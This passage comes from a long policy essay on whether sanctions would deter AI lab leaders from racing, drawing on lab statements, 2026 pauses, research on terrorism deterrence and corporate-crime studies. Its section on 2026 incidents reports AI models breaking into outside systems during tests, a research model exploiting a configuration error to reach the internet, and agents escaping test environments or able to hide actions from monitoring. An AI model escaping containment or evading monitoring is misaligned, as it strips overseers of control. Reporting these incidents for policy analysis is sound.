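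Amodei's condition is about danger as well as rivals. In his November essay, which rejects a full pause, he wrote that he believes companies can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He admitted that leading gives Anthropic more influence over other labs but also speeds up the whole field. He also said that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, though this is the company's own account.

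The plainest rejection of racing comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, he wrote on 6 September 2026 that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He also promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". A leader who would hold back alone is neither kind of racer. But Pachocki thinks that one company's restraint is not enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, read him as having one main argument left for scaling AI, which is that defenders need powerful models against attacks by other powerful models. That argument depends on what rivals do. Pachocki's promise also does not bind Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

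| Who | Date | Claim | What would slow them, on their own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | May 2015 | Someone other than Google should build AI first | A way to stop everyone |
| Zuckerberg | September 2025 | Being late is worse than wasting $200 billion | Nothing he named |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | Careful labs should hold the frontier | No less careful lab near the frontier |
| Pachocki | September 2026 | Racing at all costs is absurd | Unsolved safety problems, even if rivals continue |
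| Amodei | November 2026 | A full pause is undesirable | Concluding that safe AI is impossible |

A convincing test result could influence Pachocki and Amodei more than a fine, but neither has said how bad the result would have to be. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade above 10 percent, and wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Anthropic has kept building models despite this disagreement, so alarm among its own senior safety researchers is evidently not enough to make it stop.

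The rival that AI leaders cite as the worse actor has also changed over the years. In 2015 Altman named Google, while Amodei now names authoritarian states. Both may be sincere, because the field has changed, but if leaders can apply the same justification to a new rival, they can still use it after a law restrains the old one. The US government sometimes makes the same argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese won't. An executive who hears that from a cabinet member may reasonably conclude that he has almost no chance of being prosecuted for racing, whatever the statute's terms.

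### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic had promised to delay developing or releasing models that could contribute to a catastrophe if its safeguards were inadequate. It revised that policy in late February 2026. According to *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* (2026), from the news aggregator Atlas Daily, the company will now delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead.

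The new rule fits a conditional racer, since a lab can hold back without losing its place only if it is well ahead. Amodei says the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic might seldom meet that condition. Critics concluded that even the most cautious labs will sacrifice safety when competition grows. Anthropic's earlier promise was voluntary, and a threat of sanctions might have held the company to it. But the episode also shows how quickly a lab can abandon a public commitment to restraint when keeping it would put it at a disadvantage.

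The law may also have given Anthropic a reason to promise less. SB 53, in force since 1 January, penalizes large developers that depart from their own safety frameworks, but lets them change those frameworks if they publish the new version and explain the change. From January, Anthropic could therefore be penalized for breaking a promise to pause, but not for withdrawing it. The timing does not show that Anthropic thought this way, and the maximum fine is trivial for a company of its size. Competition is the simpler explanation. But any law that enforces only what companies have promised gives them some reason to keep their promises vague.

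### The incidents and pauses of 2026

By the end of September, four frontier developers had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. Anthropic's review covered 141,000 evaluation runs. Meta blamed a misconfiguration in tests run by Irregular, a security startup. Google's three cases dated from May, and the company disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

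Google's disclosure supports Nagin's view that the chance of detection matters more than the size of the penalty. The legal penalties for Google's silence were the same in August as in September, but by September a newspaper was asking questions. However, Google may have feared a damaging article rather than legal penalties.

The companies' decisions to slow down also came after events that could have influenced them:

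| Company and date | What it held back | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Part of its frontier training | The Hugging Face disclosure (21 July), a shutdown bill in Congress (23 July), new EU fining powers (2 August) |
| OpenAI, about 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
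| OpenAI, 28 September | The rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own researchers raised safety concerns |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | The midterm elections (3 November) and its stock market debut (19 November) |

All three of OpenAI's decisions followed a safety problem, as one would expect whether the company feared sanctions or only another breakout. Suppose an observer thinks the two explanations equally likely before the August pause. She believes a company afraid of sanctions would pause after such a breach 80 percent of the time, and a company worried only about danger would do so 70 percent of the time. After the pause, she should put the chance that fear of sanctions explains it at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53 percent, only slightly above the 50 percent she started with.

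A pause that came after a new penalty, without an incident, would be more informative. If a company afraid of sanctions would pause in that situation 40 percent of the time, and a company worried about danger would do so 5 percent of the time, the same observer should go from 50 percent to 89 percent confident that the company was afraid of sanctions. None of OpenAI's decisions was a pause of this kind.

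The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after the Hugging Face disclosure, is unlikely to have caused the August pause. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a company could owe up to $2 million for each day of a violation, and ten times as much if it ignored an emergency order. But the bill covers incidents outside "structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill would probably not have applied. The EU's new fining powers and existing hacking and negligence law were more serious threats. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) says that the escape of an unreleased model prompted the pause and that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety.

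OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own test environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce the restart until 23 October.

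Outside reviewers have confirmed only some of OpenAI's account. The day before the announcement, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

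OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This is harder to explain by fear of damages, because each notice alerts a possible plaintiff. But OpenAI may have expected the organisations to find out anyway, in which case telling them early would reduce the eventual penalty. Notices to organisations that could not otherwise have learned of the activity would be better evidence of good faith, but OpenAI has not said how many of the organisations were in that position.

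### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay is the most informative of the four because, on the company's account, no incident preceded it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei saying that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, so a false denial could expose him personally to claims of securities fraud, which makes his statement a little more credible.

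Amodei said the company wanted to protect its model weights, the files that determine how a model behaves, and to better align the model with human values. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over another American lab, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead that Amodei claims over Chinese models. An executive who cared only about speed would not have given up that time. But the delay in pretraining may not postpone the finished model by the full six weeks, since the staff can do other work in the meantime. Stronger protection for model weights also helps a lab stay ahead, because a rival that stole them would catch up at once.

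Politics may also explain the delay. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that they would need to "plant new forests" to print all their subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. A company expecting investigations might want to show that it could restrain itself. Amodei presented the delay alongside his proposals for a federal law, to demonstrate that Anthropic believes in them, so he clearly meant legislators to notice it. This motive is different from fear of punishment, since no law in force required the delay.

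A company that voluntarily accepts a six-week delay, whatever its motive, is unlikely to risk prison to avoid a two-week safety test. The delay is much weaker evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a law that stopped it for two years while its rivals carried on.

### Lobbying on liability

If a company fights a liability rule, somebody there expects the rule to have bad consequences, but it is harder to tell who would bear them. In 2024, California debated a bill that threatened individuals, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols and certify their compliance to the state. Early versions required them to certify under penalty of perjury, so an executive who knowingly signed a false certificate could in principle have gone to prison.

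Opponents including the startup investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that under that clause developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their models. Wiener said this was false because perjury requires a deliberate lie. In August 2024 he nevertheless accepted amendments that replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred.

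Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill in July, objecting in particular to enforcement before harm occurred. It later said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

OpenAI still opposed the bill after the amendments removed the perjury clause, so fear of prison cannot have been its only reason, and may not have been a reason at all. Anthropic's shift doesn't show that its leaders had feared prison either, because the amendments changed several things at once. The criminal clause would have applied only to people who lied, yet it attracted an unusual amount of attention for such a narrow provision. This is modest evidence that people in the industry pay attention to personal liability, though many of the loudest objections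 came from investors, whose own companies were mostly too small for the bill to cover.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had since helped to pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He also called for federal power to block dangerous releases. He wanted that power limited to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three, with protection against political favouritism.

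Amodei's November plan leaves in place civil claims that would cost Anthropic money if one of its models caused serious harm, which is evidence against the idea that the company lobbies only to protect itself. The plan does not show whether Amodei fears prison, because civil liability falls mostly on the company and its shareholders. The California and New York laws that Anthropic supported also rely on modest fines on companies.

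OpenAI's record in 2026 is more mixed. Alex Bores, a New York Assemblymember, accused technology companies of "messaging one thing" in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat requirements for outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments had not yet required, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. A conditional racer should welcome audits that bind everyone, so opposing them is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that it wants shared standards. It might still have preferred one federal rule to many state ones, as it argued in 2024.

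In the summer of 2026, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all published plans for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares Amodei's plan to the agency that certifies aircraft, Hassabis's to the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers, and Altman's to the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Axios, all three would enforce their rules by limiting access to models or markets. A leader who mainly feared a reckless rival would choose that kind of enforcement, and so would one who wanted to avoid personal penalties.

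In October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Companies' responses to such a bill will be hard to interpret because they could oppose it for several reasons. Investors dislike damages because they reduce the value of their shares, and company lawyers dislike uncertainty. A committed leader would also oppose damages, even if he didn't fear for himself, because they take money away from the mission. Lobbying would be evidence of executives' personal fear only if a company accepted heavy penalties for itself but fought penalties on individuals.

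### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The best evidence would be what executives wrote to each other before each decision. Altman's 2015 email became widely known through a lawsuit between Musk and Altman, and congressional subpoenas could produce similar records for 2026. Messages from early August that discussed prosecution, or from November that discussed the election, would be much better evidence than essays. But legal advice is usually privileged, so even a thorough investigation could miss the conversations in which executives are most likely to express fear of sanctions.

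Dates that legislators set in advance would also help show whether a law changed a company's behavior, because the company cannot have caused them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. If a developer changes its testing or reporting in the preceding weeks and there has been no recent incident, the law is a plausible cause. A change that applied only to New York would be stronger evidence. However, a single coincidence could be misleading because the penalties are small and there are few frontier labs.

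The timing of Anthropic's next training run, planned for January, will test its conditions. If the company starts in December because a rival has released a stronger model, it is behaving as a conditional racer. If it postpones the run again while rivals speed up, and cites an unsolved safety problem, Amodei's promise to put danger first will look more credible. Starting in January would fit either account.

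To isolate the effect of personal liability, a legislature would have to raise the penalty for executives while leaving the company's penalty unchanged. An observer could then look for changes in individual behavior, such as who signs a safety certificate, whether a chief executive asks for written advice before a release, and whether anyone resigns rather than sign. This evidence would still not show how a leader committed to racing would choose between losing the race and going to prison. No head of a frontier lab has yet faced that choice, and in each of the 2026 pauses, caution could have served the lab's interests as well as its leader's.

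## Whether people who act from conviction respond to threats

No head of a frontier lab has yet had to choose between racing ahead and avoiding prison, but people with other causes have faced similar choices. Criminologists and psychologists have studied militants and managers with strong moral views, and some of their findings bear on executives who believe their lab must lead. Much of the data comes from research on terrorism, because attacks have known dates and governments have tried many kinds of punishment. The comparison is only about motivation, and the differences between executives of lawful companies and people who kill for a political goal limit how far the findings apply.

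In 2002 the criminologist Greg Pogarsky divided people into three groups. Acute conformists obey the law without any threat, because they think the act is wrong or would be ashamed of it. Incorrigible people offend whatever the penalty. Only deterrable people change their behaviour in response to sanctions. The same person can belong to different groups for different rules, so someone who would go to prison for a cause may still be deterrable on other matters. The committed leader in the earlier example was deterrable when the rule delayed him by two weeks, but incorrigible when it banned his next model.

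### Six British measures in Northern Ireland

LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009), in *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, studied attacks by republicans, who wanted Northern Ireland to leave the United Kingdom and join Ireland. Using a statistical model of the time between attacks, they estimated how each of six prominent British measures from 1969 to 1992 changed the risk of a new attack. They called the effect backlash if attacks came faster after a measure and deterrence if they came more slowly.

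Three of the measures backfired, one worked and two had no apparent effect, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance.

| Measure | What Britain did | Risk of a new attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Falls Road curfew, 1970 | Sealed off part of Belfast for about 36 hours and searched homes | No clear change |
| Internment, from 1971 | Detained nearly 2,000 suspects without trial | Higher |
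| Operation Motorman, 1972 | Deployed over 30,000 troops | Lower |
| Criminalisation, mid-1970s | Treated jailed militants as ordinary criminals and put local police in charge of security | Higher |
| Loughall ambush, 1987 | Killed eight members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) | No clear change |
| Gibraltar shootings, 1988 | Killed three IRA members | Higher |

LaFree and colleagues count Operation Motorman as a success for deterrence, but the troops also made attacks physically harder by retaking districts that militants had controlled. The operation came in the deadliest year of the conflict, when violence may have been about to fall anyway. Similar doubts apply to the failures, such as internment, which Britain introduced while violence was already rising. Some of the later increase might have happened without it.

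Criminalisation is the measure closest to the prison terms that Congress is considering. It ended the special status that had separated paramilitary prisoners from other convicts. Prisoners refused to wear the uniform, and ten men died on hunger strike in 1981. They cared so much about being treated as political prisoners that a longer sentence would hardly have changed their behaviour. Defiance theory predicts this reaction from people who reject the label of criminal.

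A University of Maryland thesis, *Is Counter Terrorism Counterproductive*, examined the same kind of interventions using data on 3,328 attacks by groups in Northern Ireland. In five of six cases, at least one group became more active afterwards. This is weak evidence that the interventions were counterproductive, because several groups were fighting and one of them might have become more active by chance.

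*Examining Deterrence and Backlash effects in counterterrorism* (2015) applied the same method to 1,713 incidents between 1977 and 2010 involving ETA, which fought in Spain for an independent Basque state. It examined six measures, including a 1978 law that let police hold suspects for more than 72 hours without charge, a covert state-sponsored group that killed 27 people (many with no connection to ETA), and a 1992 French raid that captured ETA's entire leadership. The results mostly pointed to backlash, though important questions remain about how to interpret them.

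Other research on ETA is more favourable to enforcement. *Examining Deterrence and Backlash effects in counterterrorism* recounts Chenoweth and Perkoski's finding that arrests reduced ETA's attacks more reliably than any other option the Spanish government had. An arrest removes a person who might attack as well as frightening others, so fear may explain little of the fall in attacks.

### Repression and concessions in Israel

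Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, explain why a penalty may have little effect on someone who acts for a movement. He counts the movement's progress among the benefits of an attack, but the penalty falls mainly on him. Some people will therefore attack even if it means their own death.

They also point out that Becker's model has another side. A person compares breaking the law with obeying it, so a government can make obedience more attractive. They write the value of abstaining as

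q × U(x + G) + (1 − q) × U(x)

where x is the person's present situation, G is the reward for abstaining and q is the chance of actually getting it. Without a reward, a person who abstains gets only the situation that he was fighting to change.

Dugan and Chenoweth tested this on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians from June 1987 to December 2004. They counted 1,208 Palestinian attacks on Israeli targets. To measure what Israel did, they ran 243,448 Reuters articles through software that identified government actions, and research assistants checked the results by hand. The data covered 6,070 actions, mostly towards Palestinians. They classed some as conciliatory, such as lifting a curfew or releasing prisoners, and others as repressive, such as arrests, home demolitions and missile strikes. They then compared each month's attacks with the previous month's actions, adjusting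 for attacks in the previous four months.

| Period | Repressive actions per month | Conciliatory actions per month | Attacks after more repression | Attacks after more conciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Intifada, 1987–1993 | 14.4 | 4.0 | No clear change | Rose up to about 7 actions, then fell |
| Oslo period, 1993–2000 | 12.9 | 10.2 | No clear change | Rose up to about 12 actions, then fell |
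| Second Intifada, 2000–2004 | 29.9 | 8.1 | Rose | Fell |

Repression as a whole was not associated with fewer attacks in any of the three periods. During the Second Intifada, the estimates imply that ten extra repressive actions in a month were associated with about 23 percent more attacks the next month, or nearly two more at the average rate. Five extra conciliatory actions were associated with about 24 percent fewer attacks.

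The evidence for concessions is weaker than the study's conclusions suggest. In the First Intifada, the published coefficients imply that a month with concessions led to more attacks than a month with none unless Israel made more than about 15, and it averaged four. In the Oslo period the break-even point was about 25, and Israel averaged ten. Dugan and Chenoweth suggest that a handful of concessions may have made Palestinians doubt Israel's sincerity. Rewards also failed to stop ETA's killing in Spain, where the government granted a general amnesty in 1977 and Basque self-government from 1979, but 1978 to 1980 were the group's bloodiest years.

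Dugan and Chenoweth argue that punishing people in general causes more backlash than punishing suspects. During the Second Intifada, however, the two had almost identical estimated effects. Only the effect of general repression was statistically significant, probably in part because general repression was more than three times as common. In the Oslo period, attacks were more frequent after Israel acted against suspected terrorists specifically. Targeting only suspects may therefore protect less against backlash than it sounds.

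Repression may also look worse than it is. If Israeli intelligence warned of coming attacks, the army would have stepped up its raids before they happened, and the raids would seem to have caused the attacks. Israel also took at least one repressive action in every month of the study, so the data can't show what would have happened if it had stopped repression entirely, which Dugan and Chenoweth do not recommend.

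### Where pressure on committed people has worked

Dugan and Chenoweth review research that includes several cases in which pressure reduced violence. Benmelech and colleagues found that demolishing the homes of suicide attackers' families reduced later suicide attacks. Demolitions that Israel carried out as a precaution, or as a side effect of other operations, led to a sharp increase. Punishing relatives would be indefensible in AI law, but the finding shows that some people who are willing to die can respond to a threat against something else they value, such as their families.

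Harsh measures may work only for a while. Lyall found that indiscriminate Russian violence in Chechnya cut insurgent attacks by about 24 percent over three months, a period too short to show any delayed reaction. In Rasler's study of the Iranian Revolution, repression reduced protests at first and increased them later.

Pressure on committed people has tended to work when it made the act harder, threatened something they valued besides themselves, or deprived them of supporters they needed. The threat of personal punishment has been much less effective. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings without changing anyone's beliefs, though Enders and Sandler found that other kinds of hostage-taking then increased. ASALA, an Armenian terrorist group, quickly reduced its attacks after losing the support of the Armenian diaspora, its main constituency.

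### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people may seem immune to incentives because they hold sacred values, which they will not trade for money or other material goods. The anthropologist Scott Atran distinguished these from ordinary values, on which people compromise and change their minds when the evidence changes. As *Cultural evolution in adaptive management of grassroots activism in BC, Canada* summarises his work, a position becomes hard to negotiate when it marks a person's identity, the person identifies strongly with a group, and the group feels under threat. An offer or an unwelcome fact can then strengthen the belief.

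In the best-known experiments on this question, published in 2007, Ginges, Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students to consider hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Some versions added a material benefit for their own side, and others added a painful symbolic concession by the opposing side. Among people who regarded the issue as sacred, the material benefit increased support for violent opposition to the deal, while the symbolic concession reduced it.

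These experiments tested offers, not threats, and measured what people said about imaginary deals. *What Sustains Wars*, a review of research on people who fight for sacred causes, warns that programmes built on material incentives or punishments "could well backfire". Extending the warning to punishments is a reasonable inference, but the experiments on peace deals do not establish it.

AI leaders do not appear to treat the lead itself as sacred. Amodei announced a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model, and Altman has proposed limits on how capable AI may become. People don't bargain this way over values they hold sacred. The leaders' case for racing is also a claim about consequences, so evidence about rivals could change their minds. A leader could instead hold sacred a goal that the lead serves, such as keeping authoritarian states from controlling the technology. A fine would then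 probably be useless and might insult him, but a binding commitment by his rival could matter a great deal.

AI leaders who talk about extinction and authoritarian victory may be less calculating because of the stakes they see. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence* found that young Israeli Jews' support for violence in a conflict rested more on their sense of justice and meaning than on what the violence would achieve. It warns that people who believe their existence is at stake may stop weighing costs and benefits carefully. The same may be true of these leaders, though building a model is very different from supporting a war.

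*Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found partial support for the idea that telling people what they would lose in a conflict can change their attitudes. It concluded that a concrete future threat to democracy could change the attitudes of non-religious Israelis, for whom democracy is one of their main political values. An AI leader might similarly take more notice of evidence that racing endangers his own mission than of a larger fine.

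### Moral belief and corporate crime

Executives resemble the people in studies of business crime more closely than they resemble militants. Paternoster and Simpson (1996) tested how the threat of sanctions, the gains, shame, and people's own moral views affected their intentions to commit four types of corporate crime. The costs and benefits hardly mattered to people with strong moral objections to an act, because they would not do it anyway. In Pogarsky's terms, these people were acute conformists. Both legal and informal sanctions deterred people whose objections were weak.

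Paternoster and Simpson's participants had moral reasons to obey the rules, whereas an AI executive who believes in the race has moral reasons to break them. If strong conviction makes people ignore costs when they think obeying is right, it may also do so when they think breaking the rules is right, but the study did not test this. Its results do show that a legislature should not assume every executive makes the calculation in Becker's formula.

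*Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, a study of Australian nursing homes, found that deterrence was not significantly more effective for chief executives who had a weaker belief in the law, owned the business, or said they thought more about sanctions. Paternoster and Simpson's result might suggest instead that threats work best on executives with little respect for the law. However, a general belief in obeying the law is not the same as thinking a particular act is wrong.

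Managers may not think much about prosecution. Those interviewed for *Corporate Crime Deterrence and Corporate Control Policies* generally did not think in terms of deterrence when making ethical choices at work. They thought of legal penalties when considering embezzlement, bribery or employee theft, but not when considering offences committed for the company. An AI executive who skips a required test for the sake of his lab would be committing an offence of the second kind.

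A law can also work by changing what managers think is right. A study of a sample of American managers found that the threat of legal action did not directly affect the likelihood of misconduct. The managers' ethical judgement of the act affected it, as did the consequences they expected from being linked to the act, even without a legal penalty. Legal threats appeared to work by influencing those judgements and expectations. Obedience to authority also affected the managers' intentions to break the law, so staff at a lab might go along with a chief executive who told them that breaking a rule was necessary.

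If people obey laws partly because they think them right, an AI rule that leaders see as justified could influence them more than its penalties alone would. This effect would be strongest for rules they have requested, such as testing before release, and weakest for a ban on developing AI that they believe the world needs for its protection.

### Long sentences for climate protesters

Just Stop Oil, a British group, is a recent test case that involved no violence or war. It wanted the government to stop approving new oil and gas projects. In November 2022 its supporters climbed gantries above the M25, London's orbital motorway, and disrupted traffic over four days. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, one of the group's founders, to five years in prison for helping to plan the action, and four others to four years each. News reports described the sentences as the longest in Britain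 for non-violent protest.

The group continued its protests. In September 2024 the same judge jailed two supporters for throwing soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, one for two years and the other for 20 months. Within hours, other supporters threw soup at two *Sunflowers* paintings in the National Gallery, knowing they could face similar sentences.

In March 2025 the Court of Appeal cut Hallam's sentence to four years. Later that month, Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its campaign of disruption. It said it had won, because the new Labour government had ruled out new oil and gas licences. Prison had also taken away experienced organisers, so the group may have stopped because of the policy change, the sentences, or both. Long sentences clearly did not deter the most committed members, but they may have discouraged others from joining.

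Protesters can also benefit from punishment because a trial gives them publicity, but a frontier lab has no such use for a trial. Training a frontier model takes months, a large staff and a data centre that officials can find, whereas two or three people can throw soup in a few seconds. A prison sentence that failed to deter a protester might still end a training run, because the lab would have to continue the run while its leaders were in custody.

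### What carries over to AI executives

The studies of militants count attacks by whole movements, not the choices of individuals. If a crackdown frightens 10 militants into giving up and angers 15 new ones into joining, attacks may rise even though the threat deterred 10 people. Angry recruits are the main reason to expect backlash, but people angered by an executive's conviction can't start a rival frontier lab without billions of dollars and scarce chips. The risk that penalties will produce more racing is therefore smaller than the research on terrorism suggests.

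The sanctions also differ in legitimacy. Internment punished people without trial, and several of the other British and Israeli measures killed suspects or harmed bystanders. A conviction under an act of Congress, passed after a public debate that included the companies, is much easier to defend as legitimate. But if one party passed a law over the industry's objections and prosecuted only the companies it disliked, an executive could reasonably call the sanctions political.

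A fine means little to a billionaire, as it does to a militant who is ready to die. But the head of a listed company risks losing his reputation and his company as soon as prosecutors bring charges, long before any conviction, so he is easier to hurt than a militant. He is also easier to catch than ETA's members, who expected to live in hiding, because he cannot run the company from hiding.

The most promising similarity is that both militants and AI leaders depend on other people. Dugan and Chenoweth think militant groups weaken when the population they rely on turns away from them, and ASALA's experience fits this. An AI leader relies on employees, investors, customers and suppliers, most of whom are probably less committed than he is. But sanctions that threatened all of them at once might have the opposite effect. If prosecutors sought to dissolve a lab because its chief executive had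 lied to inspectors, thousands of employees would stand to lose their jobs and shares for something they did not do, and might well take his side. Removing him while letting the lab continue under supervision would give them less reason to support him.

A government can also offer the equivalent of concessions to an AI lab that obeys the rules: protection when it reports an incident, quick approval for models that pass their tests, and evidence that rivals are obeying too. These correspond to G in Dugan and Chenoweth's formula. The Israeli results suggest that small or unreliable rewards can be worse than none, although that finding comes from a conflict in which neither side trusted the other.

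On this evidence, prison terms would deter a committed leader from breaking rules that place little burden on his lab, but would deter him much less reliably from breaking a ban that he thinks would let a worse actor win the race. To enforce such a ban, legislators should rely more on inspectors, stop orders and staff refusing to break it than on his fear of prison.

### A study that would come closer

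A researcher could adapt the surveys used to study business crime, treating moral conviction as a possible reason to break the rules instead of a reason to follow them. She would recruit a few hundred frontier lab employees, including as many managers as possible, and a comparison group from industries such as pharmaceuticals and defence. Before showing them any scenario, she would ask how strongly they agree that their company must lead because a worse one otherwise would.

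Each participant would then read several short cases in which a manager can break a safety rule. The researcher would randomly vary the chance of prosecution, the length of the prison term, the delay that obeying would cause, and whether rivals were obeying the same rule. Participants would say how likely they would be to approve the breach, and how likely their colleagues would be.

Suppose that raising the chance of prosecution from 5 to 60 percent lowered approval of breaking the law from 40 to 15 percent among people who reject the race justification. If approval among believers fell only from 60 to 55 percent, conviction would be weakening the threat's effect. If it rose to 70 percent, that would be the first direct evidence of backlash in this group. The researcher could then test whether believers became more willing to obey when told that rivals were obeying, which would suggest that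 many of them race only because they expect rivals to.

Participants would still be answering about imaginary cases, and they would have a motive to distort their answers. Someone who opposes prison terms could exaggerate his defiance to persuade legislators that threats are useless. Anonymity and the question about colleagues would reduce this problem but not remove it. Few chief executives would take part, so the study would be better evidence of whether threats would work on the people a leader depends on than of whether they would work on the leader.

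## How executives and founders have responded to fines and prison

Governments have fined, inspected and prosecuted companies for decades, so there is evidence about real penalties as well as hypothetical ones. Criminologists have pooled studies of corporate crime, economists have compared bankers who had more to lose with those who had less, and researchers have interviewed managers who became personally accountable for their decisions. A few founders who claimed to serve a larger mission have also faced fines or prison, and their conduct before and after is public.

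### What the reviews of corporate crime found

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis of attempts to deter corporate crime. It puts 80 estimates from 58 studies on a common scale and averages them. It sorts the measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of measures.

Schell-Busey and colleagues found that neither laws nor punitive sanctions had a significant deterrent effect on their own. Regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, but this result did not hold across every type of study. Only combined measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. They recommended regular inspections with a cooperative or educational element, and compared combining measures to the "pulling levers" strategy that police developed against gang violence.

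*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier and larger review by most of the same researchers, summarised 106 studies. It also found a small but consistent effect of combined measures. The evidence on laws was too limited to show whether they deter individuals, which is what a legislator considering prison for AI executives most needs to know. Simpson and colleagues rated the evidence as low quality overall.

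CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, rated corporate deterrence "Ineffective" based on the 2014 review. The rating draws on 10 studies of punitive sanctions, 18 of regulatory policies and 5 of laws, with no significant effect in any group. But it considers only offending by companies and doesn't cover combined measures, so it is more negative than the research behind it.

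These results do not prove that punishment fails. One reason is that regulators tend to punish the worst offenders. Suppose fines cut a factory's violations from 10 a year to 8, and regulators don't fine factories that commit only 5. A study comparing the two groups at a single moment would find more violations among the fined factories, even though the fines worked. This flaw probably does not explain the whole result, because van Rooij and Fine report in *How to Punish a Corporation* that newer and better-designed studies find even weaker effects.

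The other reason is that "corporate crime" covers pollution, price-fixing, unsafe workplaces and fraud, and an average over all of them may not describe any one of them. The reviewers themselves, Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018), used their data on corporate crime in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* to argue that meta-analysis is a problematic tool for such a loosely defined subject. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) praised the 2016 review as diligent but noted that most of its tests had limits.

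Van Rooij and Fine suggest that punishment may deter only once its probability passes some threshold, which most corporate enforcement never reaches. Many corporate offenders do not know how likely or how severe the penalties are, and some hide their violations better when enforcement increases. Agencies also fail to collect the fines they impose. The Justice Department, for example, had collected only 4 percent of its penalties. Frontier labs are more likely to know the penalties and to pay them, but a lab could still hide a training run.

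The finding on combined measures supports a law that joins inspections, stop orders and personal penalties over one that relies on prison alone, but it does not show which measures produce the benefit. Governments that use several measures probably also spend more on enforcement, so some of the benefit may come from the extra inspectors.

### Bankers who married before and after a new law

The reviews contain little evidence on individual executives, but a historical change in marriage law provides some. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, when states were changing their marital property laws. Under the old laws, a wife's property largely came under her husband's control, and his creditors could take it. The new laws protected it, but only for couples who married after a certain date. Two bankers in similar jobs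 could therefore have very different amounts at stake, depending on when they had married.

A banker with $10,000 of his own might have a wife who brought another $10,000 to the marriage. Suppose a risky set of loans has an 80 percent chance of earning him $4,000 and a 20 percent chance of costing him everything his creditors can reach. If he married under the old rules, he expects to lose $800 by making the loans. If he married under the new ones, his creditors can reach only half as much, and he expects to gain $1,200. (These figures are invented.)

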